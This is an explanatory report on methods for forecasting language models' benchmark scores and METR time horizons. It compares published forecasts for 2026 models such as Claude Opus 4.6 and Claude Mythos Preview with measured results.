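Both approaches need scores that distinguish strong models from one another, and scores close to 100% no longer do. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions asked whether the models' written solutions can still distinguish them.

The researchers divided model releases into half-year periods and used each period's models to predict the capabilities of the next period's. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest older models all answered it correctly. They used only correct solutions to these questions, so the number of correct answers could not inform the prediction. The target was each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, as estimated with item response theory.

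The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two models' solutions to the same question. The method then uses the older models' known capabilities to convert these comparisons into capability estimates. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of capability.

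The baseline was easy to beat, since it is too low whenever models improve. Adding a typical half-year's progress to it would have made a harder test. Still, the judge's errors, unlike those of the other methods, did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest older one. In coding, the judge also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had no access to their reasoning.

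The method failed on the first wave of reasoning models in early 2025. In maths, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new models without reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text probably caused only part of the error.

Results in maths and science were unreliable in other periods too. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten tests in these two domains, including maths in early 2026. The improvement in the two most recent periods was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The failure in early 2025 suggests that a change in how models work can matter more than a gain in strength.

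### Models that do not exist yet

An unreleased model has no scores, so forecasters also have to predict its strength. They usually extend the trend in the strength of the best models over time, then convert the predicted strength into a score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting a newer model's score from the scores of older ones. Two predict the score directly from the model's release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a score using an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

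They tested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's scores. The table shows the root mean squared error for frontier models, in points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
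| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute when there was an intermediate measure. Release date reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute, though it has no direct effect on performance. The test included few frontier models, and some of its periods were only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

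In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model with better tools, prompts and repeated attempts. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple agent that the researchers built, and the high-elicitation forecasts also use the best results on public leaderboards.

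| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column assume high elicitation, except the one for RE-Bench. Elicitation makes a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

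The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 87%, was about 6 points too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the best results going into January 2026. The miss was smaller than the typical error of 9.5 points in the earlier test. The 54% forecast is harder to check because developers publish results from their own agents, not from the simple one that Pimpale and colleagues used. A fair check of the other two benchmarks would also need January 2026 results from comparable agents.

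It is surprising that the forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the shift to reasoning, and Apollo Research (2025), in a summary under the same title, reports that some of them thought the forecasts were too low. One possible explanation is that their curve for SWE-bench Verified rises to 100%. If a benchmark contains faulty problems that even a perfect model would fail, scores level off below 100%, and the curve's forecasts are too high near the top.

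Ho and colleagues extrapolated capability on their single scale instead of Elo ratings. On this scale, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They found that the strongest models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If this trend continued, the strongest models would reach about 4.4 by October 2028.

A forecaster can use the index formula to convert a predicted capability into a score. For example, GPT-5 should score 15% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2. After a year in which capability rises by 0.55 units, the best model should score 35%. The interval for the trend gives a range from 31% to 41%, but this leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and any change in the trend.

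The trend may already have changed once. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one break, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after. On the invented benchmark, the slower rate gives a forecast of 27% and the faster rate 42% for the same date. The break is uncertain, because their procedure also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

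Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast from September 2024, a starting date they chose as a hard case. The forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The error was small compared with the pairwise judge's failure on reasoning models in maths, perhaps because an index that averages over many benchmarks is less sensitive to a jump in one domain.

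The average can also hide a jump on the benchmark the forecaster wants to predict. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a single capability number fits that benchmark well. If it doesn't, they suggest extending the trend in the benchmark's own scores may work better. This requires enough scores on the benchmark to show a trend.

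## Can a score be forecast on a benchmark that few or no models have run?

Testing models on old benchmarks doesn't show how hard a new one is, so the forecaster has to run some models on the new benchmark or use information from outside the score table. A new model also starts with no scores, but a few cheap tests of known difficulty help to forecast the rest.

### Unknown difficulty and slope

On Epoch AI's single scale, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose a model has a capability of exactly 150, the level of GPT-5, and a new benchmark has a slope of 0.2. The model should score 98% if the benchmark's difficulty is 130, 50% if it is 150, and 2% if it is 170. Scores on other benchmarks are consistent with all three difficulties.

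One model's score on a new benchmark narrows the range of forecasts for other models but doesn't determine the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a model with a capability of 140 scores 20%, a model with a capability of 150 would be forecast to score 36% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, and 67% if it had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. If scores had no noise, a second score from a model of different capability would determine both the difficulty and the slope.

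BenchPress can't forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has run either. It needs the benchmark's mean and standard deviation to produce a score, and both have to be calculated from existing scores. Without those scores there are also no residuals from which to calculate the benchmark's two numbers in the correction, so its relation to the other benchmarks is unknown.

The order of the models is easier to forecast than their scores. If the slope is positive, a stronger model has a higher expected score whatever the difficulty. Nearly all the benchmarks in BenchPress's table correlate positively with general capability, so a forecaster can guess roughly how models will rank on a new benchmark without knowing whether the best one will score 5% or 95%.

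In *STAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for models with no known scores with forecasts for benchmarks with no known scores. Their data cover 28 benchmarks and 285 models that handle images and text. They hid either every score of a group of models or every score on a group of benchmarks, along with 40% of the other scores. The table shows mean absolute errors in points for probabilistic matrix factorisation and for their method, STAR, which adds a language model.

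| Hidden rows or columns | Matrix factorisation | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models with a mixture-of-experts design | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 models trained on human preferences | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| The 20 strongest models | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| One maths benchmark | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Three benchmarks on reading text in images | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| Three Chinese-language benchmarks | 38.9 | 12.1 |

Factorisation did three to five times worse on benchmarks with no scores (empty columns) than on models with no scores (empty rows). But its errors of 40 points exaggerate the difficulty, because predicting the overall average for every cell gave a mean error of only about 13 points in other tests on the same collection of scores. Factorisation may have done so much worse than this constant guess because it assumes that the numbers it fits for a benchmark centre on zero, and an empty column has no scores to move them.

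### The first few results

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how much the first results on a benchmark improve BenchPress's predictions. For each of the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, they set aside ten scores as a test and gave BenchPress 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the remaining ones, along with all available scores on the other benchmarks. They also built intervals meant to contain 80% of the true scores, using errors on the other 22 benchmarks to set the widths.

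| Models with a known score on the benchmark | Median absolute error | Median width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 |

The intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the test scores at every stage. Most of the narrowing came from the second five results, which reduced the interval's width by 7 points, while the next ten reduced it by only 2 more. Even with 20 known scores, a forecast of 60% would typically have an interval of about 48% to 72%. By then the benchmark's difficulty is fairly clear, and much of the remaining error presumably comes from models' particular strengths and inconsistent reporting.

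Forecasting scores on a newly launched benchmark is likely to be harder than in this test. The 23 benchmarks are popular, and the revealed scores came from a mixture of weak and strong models. The first results on a new benchmark often come from a few frontier models of similar strength, so they give little information about the slope. The test also started with five models' scores revealed, so it doesn't measure the error when only one or two are available.

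A forecaster who can choose which models to run should pick some of clearly different strength, including older ones that are cheap to run. This approach fails if the older models all score close to 0%.

### Forecasting from a description

A forecaster may have a description of a benchmark before any model has run it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how well language models can predict scores from such descriptions. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and used a language model to write a description of each test from the original papers. The descriptions covered the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule and the prompting method, but left out the benchmark's name and all results. Other language models then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

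| Prediction method | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 results | Mean absolute error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the true scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tests with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 reduced the error by about a third compared with the average. It did about as well on the 2025 results, which came out after its training data ended, so memory probably explains little of its success. Its error was also nearly the same on tests introduced in the paper reporting the result (15.1 points) as on established tests (14.7).

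A mean error of 15 points is still large, partly because the descriptions leave a lot unspecified. People find the task hard too. Seven PhD students in the field each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions, and their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

The forecasts did respond to features that affect difficulty. When Park and colleagues rewrote 50 descriptions to give between 2 and 20 answer options, the forecasts fell by an average of 15.6 points as the number of options rose. The researchers did not run the altered tests, so they could not check whether real scores would fall as far.

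The largest misses commonly came from forecasting too close to the score that random guessing would produce, or from underestimating how errors build up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error 36% of the time, but at 90% per step this falls to 12%. A small misjudgement of per-step accuracy can therefore cause a large error in a forecast for an agent benchmark.

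Web access makes such tests hard to trust. With GPT-5's built-in search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so Park and colleagues built a search tool that excluded them. Using this tool reduced the error only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points. They also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The mean error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for the average baseline. On the 23 forecasts where GPT-5 with search reported more than 50% confidence, the mean error was 9.3 points, though that is a small sample.

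Descriptions seem more useful for comparing scores. Park and colleagues paired results that differed only in which part of a dataset the model had answered, and checked whether the forecasts ranked the two parts correctly. GPT-5 did much better than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. Such forecasts could help a developer decide which version of a planned benchmark to build.

All these results are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so forecasting a current frontier model's score takes a further step. Suppose a forecast based on a benchmark's description gives GPT-4o 20%, and the true score could be 15 percentage points higher or lower. A model 20 points stronger on Epoch AI's scale (the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) could then score anything from 21% to 97%, if the benchmark's slope is somewhere between WeirdML's and ARC-AGI's. Asking a language model to forecast the stronger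 model's score directly might work better, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

### What GPT-5.5 may have remembered

GPT-5.5 predicted BenchPress's hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when the prompt used real names and 4.7 when it didn't. Each prompt included five similar models' scores on the target benchmark, so these errors, though far lower than GPT-5's 15, are not evidence of how well it can forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has taken.

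When given names, GPT-5.5 may have recalled the hidden score or a close rival's score from the same leaderboard. An unreleased benchmark has no leaderboard to recall from, so the 4.7-point figure is the safer guide, but it applies only once five similar models have scores. A better test would give GPT-5.5 real names, descriptions and other models' scores, but have it predict only scores published after its training data ended.

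### Combining statistics with a language model

STAR tries to use both the score table and written information. Wang and colleagues designed it to work in three stages:

1. A search tool collects text about the model and the benchmark from papers, Hugging Face and the web. It removes benchmark scores and limits the search for information about a model to the eight days after its release.
2. A text encoder turns each text into 1,024 numbers, and matrix factorisation uses them alongside the known scores. A benchmark's factors become vⱼ + hⱼY, where vⱼ comes from its scores, hⱼ is the encoded description, and Y is a set of weights learned from all the benchmarks. In principle, this gives even an empty column its own forecast.
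3. GPT-5.1 looks at related models and proposes an adjustment Δ, with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The final forecast is the statistical forecast plus c × Δ.

One successful correction was to the forecast for InternVL3-78B on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The statistical forecast was 95.65. GPT-5.1 found that an earlier model from the same family had scored 88.4 and that models of similar size had scored between 86.8 and 88.2. The final forecast was 88.65, which was off by 0.15 points. The correction depended on other models' scores on the same benchmark.

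STAR works well when many other models already have scores on the benchmark. In one test, each benchmark had scores from many older models, and STAR predicted the scores of 91 newer models that had an average of 1.4 known scores each. Its mean error was 5.7 points, compared with 8.2 for plain factorisation. A language model given only descriptions had an error of 16.6 points in the same test, worse than the 13.0 from guessing the overall average. Forecasting from descriptions therefore does not always improve on a constant guess, especially where most scores lie close together.

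The encoded descriptions helped little on benchmarks with no scores. Adding them to the factorisation reduced its error by 2 to 6 points on the Chinese-language and text-reading benchmarks, but increased it by almost 5 points on the maths benchmark. The remaining benchmarks, about 25, are probably too few to learn how the 1,024 numbers in each encoded description relate to difficulty. Nearly all of STAR's improvement therefore came from GPT-5.1.

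The hidden benchmarks, which include MathVista and ChartQA, are older public tests, so GPT-5.1 could remember results on them from training. Removing scores from the search results doesn't prevent this. Two of the three Chinese-language benchmarks also have English versions that stayed in the table. Even so, STAR's errors of 11 to 19 points are not clearly better than the roughly 13 points from guessing the average, although that figure comes from a different selection of scores.

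STAR did better at ranking. Its forecasts had a rank correlation with the true scores of 0.72 on the hidden maths benchmark, 0.41 on the text-reading group and 0.47 on the Chinese-language group.

Written information can also show which way to correct a forecast but not by how much. For AKI-4B, a model from Sony, GPT-5.1 lowered the forecast on CCBench, a test of Chinese cultural knowledge, citing the company's lack of experience with Chinese-language AI. The final forecast of 41.3 was still too high, as the true score was 25.7.

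### Comparing models by their answers

A benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model got wrong, so two models can both score 60% while missing different ones. Their individual answers may show which other models they resemble. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* uses stored answers to find these resemblances, even when no two models have answered the same questions.

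It first converts every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares each answer from one model with each answer from the other, and gives more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions:

similarity of two models = Σ(question similarity × answer similarity) / Σ(question similarity)

Suppose there are only two pairs. In the first, the questions have a similarity of 0.9 and the answers 0.8. In the second, the questions have a similarity of 0.1 and the answers 0.2. The models' similarity is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.74. The second pair has little effect on it because its questions are almost unrelated.

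The method uses these similarities to place all the models on a map, with similar models close together. For each benchmark, it then fits a regression that predicts score from map position, using the models that have taken that benchmark. The target model needs stored answers only on other benchmarks, but some other models must have scores on the new one to fit the regression.

The researchers tested the method on known scores for 93 models on 18 tasks from HELM and 45 models on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. They hid scores at random and compared the method with low-rank matrix completion. The table gives mean absolute errors, converted to points on a 100-point scale.

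| Models in the table | Average number with a score on each task | HELM, scores only | HELM, answers | Every Eval Ever, scores only | Every Eval Ever, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| All | About half | 10.5 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 7.0 |

Answers helped in every case, though on HELM the advantage almost disappeared once many models had scores. Forecasts were unreliable with only two other models' results, as the top row shows. The target models in that row also had fewer known scores of their own, so the lack of other models' results is not the only cause.

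The tasks are closely related, so forecasting their scores is easier than forecasting scores on a new benchmark. The HELM set includes seven maths subjects and five translation tasks, and the other set includes five difficulty levels of the same maths test. When a score on one level is missing, the scores on the other levels are usually a good substitute.

The same method can also improve an estimate from a few sample questions. With eight answered questions per task, the plain sample score had a mean error of 9.2 points on HELM and 8.1 on Every Eval Ever. An ensemble that included the new method reduced these errors to 7.3 and 5.0. With a single question per task, the error fell from 29.2 to 12.6 points on HELM and from 22.4 to 6.8 on Every Eval Ever. These gains again depended on other models' results on the same tasks.

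### Difficulty and human time

For tasks that take people minutes or hours, the time an expert needs may give an idea of the difficulty. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, linked the two. They recorded whether each model succeeded or failed on each task, then used item response theory to estimate a difficulty b for every task on the same scale as the models' ability. On METR's 170 tasks, which have human completion times, they fitted the line

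log(human time) = slope × b + intercept.

The line explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time. An increase of 1 in b corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues use the line to estimate how long people would need for tasks on benchmarks without human timings. This requires results from several models on each new task, so it doesn't work for a benchmark that no model has run. They also dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. A forecast for a stronger model would be most useful on those tasks.

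A forecaster could use the relationship in reverse to estimate models' success from human times. Suppose a model succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. Four-hour tasks should be harder by ln 4/ln 2.26, or 1.7 units of b. If each task's curve has a slope of 1, the model should succeed on about 15% of them, and on about 85% of 15-minute tasks. The model's expected score on a new benchmark split evenly between 15-minute and four-hour tasks would then be 50%.

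This calculation requires human times for the new tasks, and it assumes that the relationship found on METR's mostly software-related tasks still holds. Liu and colleagues did not test forecasts of this kind. Asking a language model to estimate the human times is a poor substitute for measuring them. Gemini 3 Pro put only 36% of SWE-bench Verified problems into the correct one of four time bands, while always choosing the band from 15 minutes to an hour would have been right for 52%.

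### What each kind of information supports

The table orders these cases from no information to results from ten models. The errors come from different models and benchmarks, and some are means while others are medians, so small differences between rows are not very informative.

| Information about the new benchmark | What a forecaster can predict | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | A rough order of the models, but no useful score | Mean of 13 to 26 points when guessing an average |
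| A description | Whether a familiar model will find it easy or hard | Mean of about 15 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Experts' completion times | An approximate success rate on similar agent tasks | No direct test |
| The model's answers to 8 sample questions | A rough score | Mean of 8 to 9 points |
| The model's answers to 50 sample questions | A score good enough to separate clearly different models | Mean of about 5 points |
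| Scores from two other models | A rough score, if related benchmarks have results | Mean of 11 to 21 points |
| Scores from five other models | A score with a wide interval | Median of 5.8 points |
| Scores from ten other models | A score almost as accurate as on an established benchmark | Median of 5.0 points |

Running the target model on a sample of the benchmark's questions measures its performance directly, so this method works even for the first model to take the benchmark. If the forecaster has the questions but the target model is not yet available, they can estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope by running older models on the sample.

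Running a model on a few of a benchmark's questions can predict its score as accurately as forecasting from a description. For a model that gets half of the questions right, a random sample of about seven estimates the score with a mean error of 15 points, the same as GPT-5's forecasts from descriptions. Descriptions are therefore most useful before the questions exist, or when running even a few of them is too expensive.

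## How did forecasts fare that were published before the measurement?

When researchers hide known scores to test forecasts, they can't always rule out that the forecaster has already seen them. A language model may remember a published score, and people may adjust a method until it fits results they already know. Forecasts published before the result avoid both problems. Between February and May 2026, several forecasters published estimates of METR time horizons for four new models, and these estimates can now be compared with METR's figures.

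### From a capability index to a time horizon

For these measurements METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It had measured or estimated how long each one takes a human expert. METR (2026) then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The curve passes through 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

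These hours measure human work. METR (2026) points out that a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, and that models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

Forecasters predict the logarithm of the horizon because each step up in capability tends to multiply the horizon rather than add a fixed number of minutes. Ho and colleagues fitted this line on their single capability scale, where C is the model's capability:

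horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale, so the formula gives 181 minutes, or about 3 hours. METR's figure is 3.4 hours. On models left out of the fit, the line had an R-squared of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for lines based on single benchmarks.

The logarithm also makes forecast errors larger in absolute terms at the frontier. Overestimating C by 0.1 multiplies the forecast by 1.45, which adds less than 5 minutes to a 10-minute horizon but 4.5 hours to a 10-hour one.

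### February: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. An independent forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, recalculated the index and fitted a line to eight models that METR had already measured, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Codex had only three usable scores and Opus only four. They had just one benchmark in common, on which Codex was slightly ahead.

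The line put Codex close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers. It put Opus far above the followers' guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because Opus scored exceptionally well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and so lowered both estimates and moved them closer together. The final forecasts were 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

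On 20 February, METR published 50% horizons of about 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the figures fell to about 12 and 5.8 hours. A penalty on steep slopes had made the curves too shallow, so they extended too far towards longer tasks and raised the 50% horizons of recent models. The forecaster ranked the two models correctly but expected a gap of less than half an hour, while the corrected gap was about six hours. The forecaster was too cautious about Opus, whose corrected result was still well above the forecast.

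When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, the forecaster added them and recalculated. Gemini did so well on ARC-AGI-2 that the benchmark now looked easier, which made Opus's score on it less impressive. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems on which Codex had a score, now looked harder. These changes moved Codex ahead of Opus, although neither had taken a new test. The fitted line gave Gemini 11 hours. The previous Gemini had fallen 18.5% short of its fitted value, so the forecaster expected a similar shortfall, which would mean about 9 hours.

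METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its page on 15 April, at about 6.4 hours, so the new scores had made the forecasts worse. The recalculated order was Gemini, Codex, Opus, while METR's order was Opus, Gemini, Codex. The forecaster posted the recalculation on the day METR published the results for Opus and Codex, so only the Gemini figure was clearly posted before METR's result.

### April and May: Claude Mythos Preview

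Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, on 7 April. The same day, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast about 16 hours, based on a straight line through 14 models from the reasoning-model era and an index calculated from developers' own scores.

A statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI made a much higher forecast in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic had published a plot of its own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal benchmarks. The consultant read the values off the plot, fitted lines to METR's horizons, and forecast a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

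Another forecaster used the same Anthropic data and reached 87 hours. Anthropic's steepest estimate was that its models had recently improved 4.28 times as fast as before. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview equaled about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If the horizon doubles every three months, a 12-hour horizon grows to 12 × 2^2.86, or 87 hours. But the forecaster also estimated by eye that the gap in the plot equaled about six months of progress, which would have given two doublings and a forecast of 48 hours.

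METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March but did not publish the result until May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR put the 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's Alex Albert said that figure was more than twice the next best model's.

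### Forecasts and results

The results in the table are METR's corrected figures, with the first published figures in brackets.

| Model and measure | Forecast | Measured | Forecast divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours (14.5) | 0.73 (0.60) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours (6.5) | 1.42 (1.27) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.72 |
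| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% (Donahue) | 16 hours | At least 16 hours | At most 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% (consultant) | 40 hours | At least 16 hours | At most 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% (third forecaster) | 87 hours | At least 16 hours | At most 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% (Donahue) | 2.7 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.87 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% (consultant) | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.77 |

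The figures in brackets are arguably the fairer test of the February forecasts, because the forecaster had fitted the line to METR's uncorrected horizons. Against those figures, the Opus forecast looks worse and the Codex forecast looks better.

In February, predicting that all three new models would match GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the published forecasts. METR had measured GPT-5.2 at the start of the month, and its corrected horizon is 5.9 hours. That prediction would have been almost exactly right for Codex, 8% too low for Gemini and 51% too low for Opus. Its average miss is a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the published forecasts. But it did badly on Opus, the only one of the three that advanced the frontier, and people usually most want to forecast the models that do.

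For the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview, the forecast of 87 hours lies outside METR's interval, while the forecasts of 16 and 40 hours lie inside it. The 80% result is more informative because it falls well within the range of METR's task lengths. At 80%, Donahue's straight line was close and the consultant's forecast was too high. But Donahue warned that the 80% figure was only a rough guide, and adding a squared term to the same line would have given a forecast of 1.4 hours.

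### What an R-squared of 0.977 leaves open

Donahue's line had an R-squared of 0.977, and the consultant's line for the 50% horizon had one above 0.99. The horizons in Donahue's fit run from 20 minutes to 12 hours, a 35-fold range, so a line can explain nearly all of the variance and still miss individual models by a wide margin.

Donahue published the data, so it is possible to check how wide the margin is. Refitting the line gives

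ln(horizon in minutes) = 0.0631 × index − 4.89

with a typical error of about 19%. Mythos Preview has an index of 186.6, which gives 16.4 hours, and a standard 90% prediction interval runs from 11.5 to 23.4 hours. Donahue gives a narrower range, from 14.5 to 21.5 hours, based on refitting the line to random subsets of the models. That range shows how much the line moves, but it leaves out how far a new model may fall from it.

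Leaving out one model at a time gives a median error of 9%, but the errors on the two newest models are much larger. Without Opus 4.6, the line predicts 8.3 hours for it, 31% below the measured 12. Without Codex, it predicts 7.7 hours, 32% above the measured 5.8. These predictions are close to the February forecasts, even though Donahue used a different index and more models. The two models have similar general capability but very different time horizons, so a method that uses only general capability cannot predict the difference.

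The shape of the curve matters too. Donahue tried six shapes on all 19 models with both an index and a METR result:

| Curve | R-squared | Forecast for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Two straight pieces | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |

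The cubic has the highest R-squared and the only forecast below METR's interval. A more flexible curve always fits the known models at least as well as a simpler one of the same type, but it can bend up or down after the last known model.

Errors in the index add to this. Donahue found that an index based on developers' own scores is about 6 to 11 points higher than one based on outside tests. On the refitted line, a gap of that size changes the horizon by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so a new model's score from one index can't be used reliably with a line fitted to the other. Single benchmarks were even less reliable. Six gave forecasts ranging from 5.4 hours (GPQA Diamond) to 18.1 hours (Humanity's Last Exam), with a median of 10.5. Mythos Preview had scored higher than any earlier model on all six, and its scores on several were close to the maximum.

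### How firm is the measurement?

Dividing a forecast by METR's result treats the result as exact, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR used only its private tasks, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The February forecast of 8.7 hours was too low compared with the original estimate, but too high compared with the one from private tasks.

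Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus's 50% horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed record was better. The original failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

Errors in the time people are recorded as needing for each task also affect the results. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. The other times are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either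 direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasts of the trend are therefore easier to check than forecasts for a single model.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that task difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily after that. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted partly to models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may have the wrong slope for models with longer horizons.

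All the February forecasts for Opus and Codex fall inside METR's intervals, but this is weak evidence in the forecasts' favour. The intervals mostly reflect how much the result might change with a different set of tasks. The forecaster was predicting the result on the existing set, which METR also used for the eight models in the fit.

### The ceiling of the task suite

None of these 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated before METR published the result for Mythos Preview. The consultant had predicted this problem when publishing the 40-hour forecast and suggested using the 80% horizon as the test.

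METR's curve shows how little the suite could do to separate the three forecasts. Suppose Mythos Preview has the same slope as Opus 4.6, about 0.6. Its expected success rate on 30-hour tasks would then be:

| 50% horizon | Success rate on 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 41% |
| 40 hours | 54% |
| 87 hours | 65% |

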